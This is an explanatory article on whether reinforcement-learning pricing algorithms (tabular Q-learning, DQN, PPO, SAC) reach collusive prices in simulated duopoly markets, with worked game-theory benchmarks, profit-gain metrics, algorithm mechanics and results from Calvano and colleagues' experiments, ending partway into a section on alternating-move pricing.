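# Do reinforcement-learning pricing algorithms compete or collude? Repeated duopoly pricing games and their lessons for regulation

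## What is a repeated pricing game, and when is its outcome collusive?

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a product's price without a person approving each change. Many follow fixed rules, such as staying just below the cheapest competitor. Others use reinforcement learning. They try out prices, observe the profit from each and move towards those that have earned the most. Economists and computer scientists have let pairs of these programs compete in simulated markets, and prices often end up well above the competitive level, although the programs exchange no messages and nobody instructed them to cooperate. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), and most later experiments reuse its simulated market.

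Researchers call the phenomenon algorithmic collusion. It worries regulators because competition law has mostly targeted explicit deals between sellers, such as those made in the backroom meetings described in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), and algorithmic collusion involves no such meetings. But researchers use "collusion" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement over what the programs do comes from measuring them against different benchmarks.

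### The game and its two benchmarks

Two firms (a duopoly) sell the same product or similar ones. In each round, both choose a price without seeing the other's choice. Customers then decide what to buy, and each firm earns its price minus its unit cost on every unit it sells. The next round starts under the same conditions. The firms can see past prices before they choose again, but in the usual set-up a pricing program receives only the two prices from the previous round.

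The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. The upper benchmark is the monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit and is the price a single owner of both would charge. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever the reason for it, and the outcome is collusive when both firms settle on such prices.

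Since the game is repeated, a firm also has to weigh profit now against profit later. It does this with a discount factor, δ, which makes a euro earned in the next round worth δ euros today, a euro earned two rounds away worth δ², and so on. A firm with δ = 0 cares only about the current round, and one with δ near 1 is very patient.

### Three models of demand

The two benchmarks depend on how customers respond to prices, which the experiments model in three ways. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) ran the same algorithms with all three models in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

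In the **standard Bertrand** model, the products are identical and the cheaper firm takes every customer, while firms with equal prices split the market. Deng and colleagues set total demand to 1 − p at price p and cost to zero. At any shared price above cost, a firm that cuts its price slightly doubles its sales, so the Nash price equals cost, and the Nash price and Nash profit are both 0. The monopoly price, which maximises p(1 − p), is 0.5. If both firms charge it, each earns 0.125.

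The **Bertrand-Edgeworth** model adds a limit on how much each firm can supply, here 0.6 against a maximum demand of 1. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, customers whom the cheaper firm cannot serve go to the more expensive one, which sells max{0, 1 − p − 0.6} at price p. The paper keeps 0 as the Nash price, but pricing at cost is not an equilibrium under this rule. If both firms charge 0 and one raises its price to 0.2, it still sells 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 units and earns 0.04 instead of nothing. *Existence of equilibria in quantum Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly game* (2010) gives the general result that, under this way of passing on unserved customers, an equilibrium in fixed prices requires each firm's capacity to be at most a third of maximum demand, and 0.6 is far above that.

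In the remaining equilibrium, both firms randomise their prices. With a capacity of 0.6, prices range from about 0.07 to 0.20 and average a little under 0.10. Each firm's expected profit is 0.04, about a third of the monopoly profit, even though both are competing as hard as they can. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) states the rule differently, so that the higher-priced firm sells nothing even when the lower-priced firm has run out. Pricing at cost is then an equilibrium again, but the market is slightly odd because some willing customers are left unserved.

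The **logit** model drops the assumption that everyone buys from the cheapest seller. The products differ somewhat, customers differ in what they like, and a lower price wins more of them without winning all. Demand for firm i's product is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+1}$$

where a is the quality of the product, p its price and μ the degree of differentiation. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. As μ shrinks towards zero the products become perfect substitutes and the model approaches standard Bertrand. Economists use logit demand widely in empirical work, which is one reason Calvano and colleagues chose it. Another attraction for simulations is that profit changes smoothly with price, with no cliff at the point where one firm becomes the cheaper.

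### The logit baseline in numbers

The usual parameters are quality 2, unit cost 1 and differentiation 0.25. Both benchmarks then follow from short conditions. A firm that takes its rival's price as given does best where

$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-q}$$

and a joint owner who moves both prices together does best where

$$p - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-2q}.$$

The only difference is in the denominators. A single firm counts every customer who doesn't buy from it as lost, including those who buy from the rival (1 − q). A joint owner counts only those who buy nothing (1 − 2q). That group is much smaller, so the joint owner's margin is larger.

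Solving the first condition gives a Nash price of 1.473, at which each firm serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 per round. Solving the second gives a monopoly price of 1.925, at which each firm serves 36% of customers and earns 0.337 per round. At the monopoly price, customers who buy pay 0.45 more, and the share who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

Now let each firm choose between these two prices only. The table gives the profit of the row firm, then that of its rival.

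| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Firm charges 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by pricing low, whatever its rival does. It earns 0.368 rather than 0.337 if the rival prices high, and 0.223 rather than 0.118 if the rival prices low. Yet both firms would earn about 50% more if they both priced high than if they both priced low.

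With the full range of prices, the temptation to undercut is greater because the undercutter need not drop to 1.473. Against a rival charging 1.925, the best single-round price is about 1.66, which earns 0.412. The undercut firm earns about 0.201, less than it would under ordinary competition.

### How repetition can hold prices up

Played once, the game has a clear answer, and it is the Nash price. Played over and over, it has many. If each firm expects an undercut today to bring low prices tomorrow, it may prefer to leave its price where it is. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, describe tacit collusion in these terms: firms keep prices up without communicating, because each expects retaliation if it deviates. They add two requirements. The retaliation has to cost the deviating firm more than it gained, and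 the other firm must find it worthwhile to carry the retaliation out once the moment comes. (The word "tacit" here is the economist's, and has no bearing on whether a court would find an agreement.)

The general result is the folk theorem, which says that if players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it can be an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved that in two-player games this remains true when threats must be credible, meaning that each player would want to carry them out. They also set out an older, simpler version by James Friedman, which covers any outcome that both players prefer to the one-shot Nash outcome. In this version, the threat is that after any deviation both players will play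 the one-shot Nash equilibrium forever.

Economists call a strategy of this kind a grim trigger, and for the logit baseline it is easy to work out how patient the firms must be. A firm that stays at the monopoly price earns 0.337 in every round. One that makes the best undercut earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every round after that. Write π with the subscripts M, D and N for the monopoly, deviation and Nash profits. Staying is at least as good when

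$$\frac{\pi_M}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; \pi_D + \frac{\delta\,\pi_N}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi_D-\pi_M}{\pi_D-\pi_N} = \frac{0.412-0.337}{0.412-0.223} \approx 0.39.$$

Calvano and colleagues estimate that firms can sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least about 0.4. In the two-price version, the threshold falls to 0.21 because a firm cannot make the most profitable price cut. In standard Bertrand competition between two firms, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1/2, since a firm that undercuts its rival doubles its profit for one round and then earns nothing. With n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so adding a third firm raises it to about 0.67.

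These thresholds are low. A discount factor of 0.39 corresponds to an interest rate of more than 150% *per round*, and a round of online pricing may last an hour. At δ = 0.95, a common setting in the simulations, staying at the monopoly price is worth 6.75 in total and undercutting is worth 4.65. The punishment can also be short. One round at the Nash price lowers the deviating firm's profit by 0.115, while the undercut raises it by 0.074, so a single round of punishment followed by a return to the monopoly price is enough for any δ above about 0.65. A program that stores only the last round's prices can play the grim trigger by charging the monopoly price if both firms did so in that round and the Nash price otherwise.

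Repetition does not make high prices inevitable. Charging the Nash price in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many outcomes in between, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which one an industry will reach. If firms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument does not apply to the simulated programs because they have no information about when the run will stop.

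If two firms are reasonably patient, theory allows both the competitive and the collusive outcome, so researchers have to run experiments to see which one two learning programs reach.

### Profit gain, and what a high score is worth

To compare runs across markets, researchers rescale average profit so that 0 is the Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

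Calvano and colleagues call this the profit gain, and almost everyone has adopted it. The equivalent price index, (p − p_N)/(p_M − p_N), uses prices instead of profits; Deng and colleagues report both. The two can differ a good deal. If both firms charge 1.699, halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.5 but the profit gain is 0.71, because the first price increases above the Nash price add more profit than later ones. If one firm charges the monopoly price and the other the Nash price, the average price index is still 0.5, but the average profit gain drops to 0.17.

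It is tempting to read Δ as a measure of how well the programs have learned to cooperate. It isn't one, and the simplest way to see this is to score two programs that have learned nothing. In most logit experiments the permitted prices run from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, with a margin of a tenth of the distance between them, so from 1.428 to 1.970. Suppose both firms draw a price at random from that interval in every round. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, gives 40% as the benchmark for uniform pricing. A direct calculation comes out higher. Treat the two prices as independent and uniform over the interval, and average one firm's logit profit over all pairs of prices (a double integral, which needs numerical methods). The mean profit is 0.283, and

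$$\Delta = \frac{0.2827-0.2229}{0.3375-0.2229} \approx 0.52.$$

On a grid of fifteen evenly spaced prices, which is what tabular programs normally use, the answer is about 0.50.

This happens because nearly all of the price interval lies above the Nash price, so a firm that picks at random will on average price above Nash. A profit gain of 0.5 is therefore not evidence of learning by itself, and a program that is still experimenting a lot when its profit is measured will get part of its score from the experimenting. Against a rival that prices at random, a firm does best by always charging about 1.58, which earns it 0.315 per round, compared with 0.283 if it also prices at random.

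The price grid can also distort the lower end of the scale. Calvano and colleagues' fifteen prices do not include the exact Nash price. Two firms that both charge the nearest price below it score −2%, and two that charge the nearest price above it score 12%. The effect is larger in standard Bertrand. With fifteen evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1, the lowest price above cost is 1/14, or about 0.07. If both firms charge it, each earns 0.033. Neither can gain by changing its price, because a lower price would be zero and a higher one would lose every customer, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game on the grid. Its profit gain is 0.27 and its price index is 0.14. In the 2024 paper, Deng and colleagues classify a run as collusive when the two firms' prices are close together and the index exceeds 0.05. This equilibrium would therefore count as collusive, as would the random-price equilibrium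 of their Bertrand-Edgeworth market, which has an average index of about 0.19.

### Collusive outcome and enforced collusion

Even when the benchmark is sound and the score is far above chance, prices alone don't show why neither firm undercuts the other. A price cut may be unprofitable because of the response it would provoke from the other firm. Supracompetitive prices sustained in this way are enforced collusion. Alternatively, undercutting may be very profitable, but the program has failed to discover this.

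Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues adopt the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which collusion requires "a reward-punishment scheme", and note that high prices do not prove collusion. Their example is a 2008 study by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, who let learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and they held back more when they were short-sighted or had no memory of past rounds. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for what it did earlier, so the threat of retaliation could not have kept those prices up. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) later called such cases spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine, in *Algorithmic collusion*.

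Because customers pay the same in both cases, "collusive outcome" here refers only to the prices, not to what produced them. But the two kinds of outcome do not hold up equally well when a firm starts looking for a better price. Frick notes that a program that always charges a high price is easy to exploit. In the logit baseline, its rival can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 0.412 in every round from then on. If the program instead responds by charging the Nash price permanently, the same cut earns the rival 0.412 once and 0.223 in each later round.

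## How do Q-learning, DQN, PPO and SAC learn to set a price?

How a pricing program tries out prices and learns from the resulting profits determines whether it ever discovers that a lower price would earn more. Most of the experiments use one of four algorithms: tabular Q-learning, deep Q-networks (DQN), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC).

### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In the pricing game, the state is the pair of prices from the last round, the action is the firm's next price, and the reward is its profit in that round. The program has no formula for demand and no information about its rival's costs or profits. Each round, it receives the state, charges a price and collects a profit. A policy is a rule for choosing a price in each state. The program looks for the policy that earns the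 highest total profit, usually with later profits discounted by a factor δ per round.

The standard theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the profit and the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen price, through a rule that never changes. A rival with a fixed policy fits this assumption because its price depends only on last round's prices, so the learning program can treat it as part of the market. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy in this setting if it keeps trying every price in every state while increasingly choosing the price that looks best.

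A rival that is also learning breaks the assumption that the environment stays the same. Suppose both firms charged 1.925 last round and one of them charges 1.925 again. Early in the run the rival may do the same, and the firm earns 0.337. Later the rival may have learned to charge 1.473 in that state, and the same price now earns the firm 0.118. An average of the two profits fits neither the rival's earlier behavior nor its later behavior. The rival has the same problem in learning about the firm. Calvano and colleagues therefore note that nothing guarantees in advance that two Q-learning programs will settle down, or that each will end up with a best reply to the other, so researchers have to check both at the end of a run. Using a newer algorithm such as SAC does not remove the problem, because the proofs behind SAC also assume an unchanging environment.

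### Tabular Q-learning

Tabular Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the firm's total discounted profit if it charges p now, in state s, and the best price in every later round. If the table were correct, the firm could simply find the row for last round's prices and charge the price with the largest entry.

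The table starts out wrong, and the program corrects it one entry at a time. After charging p in state s, earning a profit π and arriving in state s′, it computes

$$Q_{new}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{old}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{old}(s',p')\right].$$

The term in brackets is a new estimate of the same quantity, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best entry in the new row. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards this estimate, and is 0.15 in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues. A high rate makes the program forget old experience quickly.

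With 15 permitted prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The table has one cell for each price in each state, or 3,375 cells. It would need 759,375 cells if the program remembered two rounds instead of one.

The two-price game, with its payoffs of 0.337, 0.118, 0.368 and 0.223, has four states and eight cells, so it is small enough to follow by hand. Calvano and colleagues start each cell at the discounted total its price would earn if charged forever against a rival that prices at random. The high price earns an average of (0.337 + 0.118)/2 = 0.2275 per round. At δ = 0.95, a constant stream is worth twenty times its per-round amount, so the high-price cells start at 4.55. The low price earns an average of 0.2955 per round, so its cells start at 5.91.

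Now suppose both firms charged 1.925 last round and both do so again. (For the program this is an experiment, since its table favours the low price.) It earns 0.337, and the next state is the same as the last one. The new entry for the high price in that state is

$$0.85 \times 4.55 + 0.15 \times (0.337 + 0.95 \times 5.91) = 4.76.$$

The other seven cells don't change. If the rival had undercut, the profit would have been 0.118 and the new entry 4.73, almost the same. Most of the sum in brackets (5.61 out of 5.95) is the table's current estimate of future profits, so a single bad round changes the entry only slightly. If the low-price cell didn't change, both firms would have to charge 1.925 for 22 rounds before the high price had the largest entry in its row.

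A program that always charged the top-ranked price might never try the others, so Q-learning mixes in random ones. In round t the program picks a price uniformly from the grid with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

and otherwise charges the top-ranked price. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a value that Calvano and colleagues examine in detail, it begins by pricing entirely at random. After 100,000 rounds it still experiments 67% of the time, and after a million rounds 2% of the time. Random exploration alone visits each cell about 20 times on average over the whole run. The schedule ignores what the program has learned, so a price that has done badly a hundred times is as likely to come up in an experiment as one that looks promising.

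The maximum in the update rule makes Q-learning an off-policy algorithm. The program values the next state as if it were going to charge the best price there, even if its next price is a random experiment. It can therefore learn about one policy while following another, and in principle it could learn from old records of prices that an earlier policy chose. An on-policy algorithm estimates how well its current policy does, so it needs data from that policy. The tabular programs in these experiments do not learn from old records, because they use each round once and then discard it.

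### DQN: a network in place of the table

A deep Q-network takes last round's prices as input and estimates the value of every price on the grid. It still needs the grid because the program compares these estimates and picks the price with the highest one. As before, the program explores by sometimes choosing a random price, and does so less often over time.

In a network, unlike in a table, each weight affects many estimates, so when the program corrects its estimate for a price of 1.70, the estimates for nearby prices and similar states move too. With logit demand this is mostly helpful, since similar prices earn similar profits. It is riskier in standard Bertrand competition, where profit drops to zero once a firm's price rises above its rival's, because a network tends to smooth over such jumps. In both cases, the program still doesn't find out what the prices it didn't choose would have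 earned. It only extends what it observed to similar cases, unlike programs that use an economic model to calculate the missing profits. The network doesn't save memory in a game this small. Deng and colleagues (2025) use networks with two hidden layers of 64 nodes each. With two inputs and fifteen outputs, such a network has 5,327 adjustable weights, which is more than the table has cells.

To train the network, the program compares its estimate for a past round with a target,

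$$y = \pi + \delta \max_{p'} \hat{Q}(s',p'),$$

and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, p))². The target has the same form as the bracket in the tabular rule, but DQN adds a store of past experience and a second network.

The store, or replay memory, records the state, price, profit and next state of each recent round. At each step the program trains on a small random batch of these rounds. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first DQN paper, gives two reasons for this. Consecutive rounds are very similar, so training on them in order is inefficient. The current weights also determine the next data the program trains on, and this feedback can cause oscillation, which averaging over many past rounds helps to prevent. Because those rounds come from older versions of the policy, the method has to be off-policy. The paper gives this as its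 reason for building on Q-learning.

The second network, the target network Q̂, is a delayed copy of the first. Without it, raising the estimate for one state would also raise the estimates for similar states, including the next state, and so raise the target. The delay weakens this feedback loop. Some versions update the copy after a fixed number of steps, while others move it slightly towards the first network at every step.

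Storing past rounds has a drawback in a pricing game that it does not have in an Atari game, because old rounds record how the rival used to behave. Frick therefore treats the size of the store as a setting that controls how heavily the algorithm smooths over changes in the rival's behavior. A large store makes updates steadier but includes some outdated rounds.

### PPO: adjusting the policy directly

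Q-learning and DQN estimate values and derive prices from them, whereas PPO learns the policy directly. Its network takes last round's prices, s, and returns a probability distribution over the next price, σ(p | s). The program then draws a price from that distribution. Because the policy is already random, PPO doesn't need a schedule of random experiments.

PPO is a policy-gradient method, which makes a price more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse. The difference from usual is called the advantage, written Â. It equals the discounted profits that followed the price minus a second network's estimate of what the policy normally earns from that state. For example, if a policy picks 1.925 or 1.473 with equal probability and the rival charges 1.473, the program earns 0.118 at the high price or 0.223 at the low one in that round, an average of 0.1705. Based on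 that round alone, the low price has an advantage of +0.0525 and the high price one of −0.0525. The full calculation also includes profits from later rounds, which reflect any reaction from the rival.

The program nudges its weights θ in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \sigma_\theta(p_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right],$$

an average over a batch of recent rounds. It would be economical to take many such steps on each batch. But the advantages describe the policy that collected the data, and they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on one batch often changed the policy so much that its performance collapsed. PPO limits the incentive to move. Let r be the probability of a price under the new policy divided by its probability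 under the old one. The program then maximises

$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest end of it, and c is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy charged some price with probability 0.10 and the advantage was positive. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.08. If an update has mistakenly raised the probability of a price with a negative advantage to 0.15, the minimum is the unclipped term, so lowering the probability still improves the objective. The limit applies to only one batch at a time. Each batch starts from the new policy, so ten batches in a row could raise the probability from 0.10 to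 about 0.62.

In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with c = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. (Deng and colleagues call the method "gradient clipping", but that name normally refers to a cap on the size of the gradient. PPO clips the probability ratio.)

After several passes over a batch of data, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy, which makes it an on-policy method. The recent data show the rival roughly as it currently behaves, but PPO needs a steady supply of them.

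PPO can set discrete or continuous prices, and Deng and colleagues tested both versions in their 2024 paper. In the discrete version, the network outputs a probability for each price on the grid. In the continuous version, it outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the program also adjusts the standard deviation. The program then draws a price from this distribution and forces it into the permitted range. In both versions, exploration tends to fade as successful prices become more probable, and the basic objective doesn't prevent it from fading too early. Schulman and colleagues suggest an optional bonus for randomness, but they did not use it in their robotics tests.

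### SAC: an actor, a critic and a price on randomness

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, an algorithm that makes randomness part of its goal. SAC trains two kinds of network together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the value of any price in any state, much like a DQN. The actor is the policy, and it returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. SAC draws a number from this distribution and uses a squashing function to map it into the permitted price range, so prices are not limited to a grid.

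Because the critic's estimate varies smoothly with price, the program can calculate whether a slightly higher price would raise the estimated value, and adjust the actor accordingly. PPO has to infer this from which of its random prices happened to do well. SAC's weakness is that the actor also shifts toward prices whose value the critic has overestimated, so most versions train more than one critic. Haarnoja and colleagues use the lower of two estimates, while the version in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages several, and Frick averages two.

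"Soft" refers to what the algorithm maximises, which is profit plus a reward for being unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \delta^t\left(\pi_t + \tau\,H(\sigma(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right].$$

H is the entropy of the policy, the average of −log σ(p | s). On a grid of 15 prices, it is 0 for a policy that always charges the same price and about 2.71 for one that picks uniformly. The temperature τ sets how much profit the program will give up for more entropy. If the policy could take any shape, the best one would choose each price with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ). In the two-price example, after the update above, the low price had a value of 5.91 and the high price 4.76. The best policy would then charge the low price 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, 76% at 1 and 56% at 5. A program with a high temperature will therefore keep testing a price even when its current estimated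 value is lower.

The right temperature depends on the size of the profits and on how far learning has progressed, so Haarnoja and colleagues let the program adjust it. The user sets a target for the policy's average entropy across states, and the temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Because the target is an average, the policy can be almost fixed in a state where one price is clearly best and remain random where the critic estimates similar values for different prices. An ε-greedy program experiments at the same rate in every state.

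The critic's target for a stored round is

$$\pi + \delta\left[\hat{Q}(s',p') - \tau \log \sigma(p' \mid s')\right],$$

where p′ is a new draw from the current actor. The store supplies the state, the price, the profit and the next state, but the program asks its present policy what it would do from there. This is what makes SAC off-policy and lets it train on old rounds.

Frick's programs can store up to 100,000 rounds, but his main simulations last only 50,000, so they never discard any. By the end, the average round in a training batch is 25,000 rounds old. The programs also train most often on early rounds, because those have been in the store the longest. With a batch of 128 at every step, a program will have trained on round 1,000 about 500 times by the end of the run, and on round 25,000 about 89 times.

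Deng and colleagues credit PPO with using data efficiently, and it does get more out of each batch than older policy-gradient methods, which take only one step per batch. Frick writes that on-policy algorithms, such as PPO, need far more data to learn a good policy than algorithms such as SAC, which store past rounds and can reuse each one hundreds of times. In a robotics task reported by Haarnoja and colleagues, a mechanical hand learned to turn a valve in 3 hours with SAC, against 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO. The hand had no rival learning alongside it, so its old data remained valid.

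### Discounted profit or average profit

All four algorithms have a version that maximises discounted profit, which requires the user to choose the discount factor δ. Deng and colleagues (2024) use 0.95 for the tabular algorithms and 0.99 for the others. If rounds are short, these values make a firm more impatient than any real one. With hourly rounds, a firm with δ = 0.95 values a euro earned this time tomorrow at 29 cents. Frick calculates that with half-hour rounds and δ = 0.99, a euro earned a year from now is worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ euros.

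Moving δ closer to 1 is the obvious remedy, but it causes numerical problems. With hourly rounds, an interest rate of 5% a year means a δ of about 0.999994. A firm that earns the monopoly profit of 0.337 in every round then has a total value of about 60,000, while the best undercut changes its profit in the current round by less than 0.1. The program would have to detect differences of that size between very large, noisy estimates.

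Frick gives another reason, drawn from 2019 work by Naik and colleagues, that applies to neural networks in particular. One policy may earn more discounted profit than another from some starting prices and less from others. A large enough table can hold a policy that is best from all starting prices, but a network may be unable to represent that policy. Discounted profit then gives no single ranking of the policies the network can represent.

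The average-reward formulation drops the discount factor and ranks policies by their long-run profit per round, π̄. The value of a price becomes the amount by which it lifts profits above that average, now and in the rounds that follow:

$$q(s,p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi - \bar{\pi} + v(s')\right],$$

where v(s′) is the same kind of value for the next state. Take two firms that both charge the monopoly price, so that π̄ is 0.337. The best undercut adds about 0.07 in its own round. If one round at the Nash price follows and both firms then return to the monopoly price, that round subtracts about 0.11, and the undercut has a value of about −0.04. The numbers stay small whether a round lasts a minute or a week. The program doesn't know π̄ either, so it keeps a running estimate and corrects it as it learns.

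*RVI-SAC* (2024) and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), the version Frick draws on, adapt SAC to this objective. Both show that SAC's way of improving a policy still works when the aim is a higher long-run average of profit and entropy. Readers can't tell from an algorithm's name which objective a study used. Deng and colleagues (2025), for example, print DQN's pseudocode in average-reward form but its gradient in discounted form.

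Dropping the discount factor makes a firm that maximises average profit in effect infinitely patient, because any temporary gain or loss disappears from a long-run average. In the theory of repeated games, patience makes threats of punishment effective. The method also requires that the long-run average not depend on where the firms start. Continual random pricing helps meet this requirement, but a frozen policy can violate it, because without the randomness the same two programs may settle at different prices from different starting points.

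### The four algorithms compared

| | Price space | On-policy or off-policy | Source of exploration | What one observation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tabular Q-learning** | Grid | Off-policy, without a store | Random prices at a declining rate | The estimate for one price in one state |
| **DQN** | Grid | Off-policy, with a store | Random prices, usually at a declining rate | Estimates for many prices and states |
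| **PPO** | Grid or continuous | On-policy | The policy's own randomness | Probabilities of many prices, in many states |
| **SAC** | Continuous | Off-policy, with a store | The policy's own randomness, which the entropy term keeps up | Estimates for many prices and states |

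## What happens when two Q-learning programs compete on price?

In their 2020 experiment, Calvano and colleagues put two tabular Q-learning programs into the logit market, with fifteen permitted prices, and let them play until their strategies settled. Because the researchers could not know which settings a real firm would choose, they tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 speeds at which random exploration fades. Random exploration visits each cell of the table about 4 times at the fastest speed and about 450 times at the slowest. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations.

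A session ended when neither program's top-ranked price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive rounds, or after a billion rounds if that never happened. Nearly all sessions settled, but they took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole range of settings. It tended to be highest when the programs learned slowly and explored a lot, but it fell if they learned too slowly or explored too much.

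In the main case, with a learning rate of 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the average profit gain is 85%. Two firms charging the same price would earn this at a price of about 1.77, which is 20% above the Nash price and roughly 65% of the way from there to the monopoly price. Random pricing would give a profit gain of about 50%, but the programs have almost stopped pricing at random by the time a session settles, so it cannot explain this result.

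In 28% of sessions, both firms ended up charging the same price in every round. In another 37%, each firm's price was constant but the two prices differed. The rest ended in cycles, mostly of two rounds, which may just alternate around a target price that isn't on the grid. Longer cycles made up 12% of sessions and had a lower average profit gain, 79%. In about half of all sessions, each program's behavior was a best reply to the other's policy. In the other half, the average program was close to a best reply, since the loss from imperfect replies across all sessions was only 0.2%.

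Prices were much lower in cases where theory rules out collusion. The profit gain fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, and programs with no memory of past prices also scored little more than the 12% that the price grid alone can produce. Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices in the main case to the programs learning to punish price cuts, an explanation that later researchers have tested further.

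### More firms, unequal firms and changing markets

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time, keeping the same learning and exploration settings unless noted.

| Change from the main case | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% (about 75% with more exploration) |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost is half the other's | 76% |
| One firm's unit cost is a quarter of the other's | 71% |
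| Random demand, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Identical products | above 77% |
| 100 permitted prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Price range extended down to just below cost | above 60% |

The fall with more firms occurs partly because the programs fail to learn. Each extra firm multiplies the size of the table by fifteen, while the exploration schedule stays the same. Random exploration visits each cell about 20 times with two firms, about once with three and only about 0.05 times with four, so many cells in the four-firm tables probably keep their starting values. This makes the 56% hard to interpret. With three firms, making exploration fade more slowly recovered about half of the loss. For comparison, Calvano and colleagues cite early laboratory experiments with people, in which tacit collusion was common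 with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four, although some later experiments found more of it.

Longer memory enlarges the table in the same way, and Calvano and colleagues left that test to a supplement.

The programs still colluded when the firms differed, although economists usually expect differences to make tacit collusion harder because the firms have to settle on a division of the profit as well as a price level. When costs differed, maximising joint profit would have meant shifting sales to the low-cost firm, but the programs settled on prices that gave the high-cost firm a disproportionate share of the gain. Calvano and colleagues attribute the lower score to this rather than to any trouble in coordinating. Differences in demand had a similar effect.

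In the tests with random demand, the appeal of buying nothing took one of three equally likely values each round, and the programs had no information about which one when they set their prices. With the larger shocks, the 1 in the logit formula becomes 0.37, 1 or 2.72, so demand varies considerably. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), Q-learning programs could observe the shocks, and at high discount factors they charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was strong or weak.

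Entry and exit disrupted collusion more than any other change to the market itself. A newcomer arrived at random and stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, and fewer than 10% of sessions ended with each program playing a best reply. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting shocks to a single firm's costs or demand. Such shocks could make collusion harder, because a firm cannot tell whether its rival cut prices because its costs fell or to undercut the firm.

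The starting values in the table mattered somewhat too. The profit gain stayed well above 70% in every version, and was lowest when the table started from a rival that always charges the Nash price or plays the grim trigger. When every cell started at the same very high value and the programs did no random exploration at all, they reached almost the full monopoly profit. (A high starting value makes each price disappoint when the program first tries it, so the program moves on to the others without needing random experiments.)

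### Firms that take turns

Two sellers' programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had the firms take turns setting prices, so that each price lasts two rounds. The figures here come from the 2020 revision. The market is standard Bertrand with the same cost and demand as before, and the firms choose from seven prices: 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. Each program's choice depends only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 cells, compared with 3,375 in the simultaneous game.

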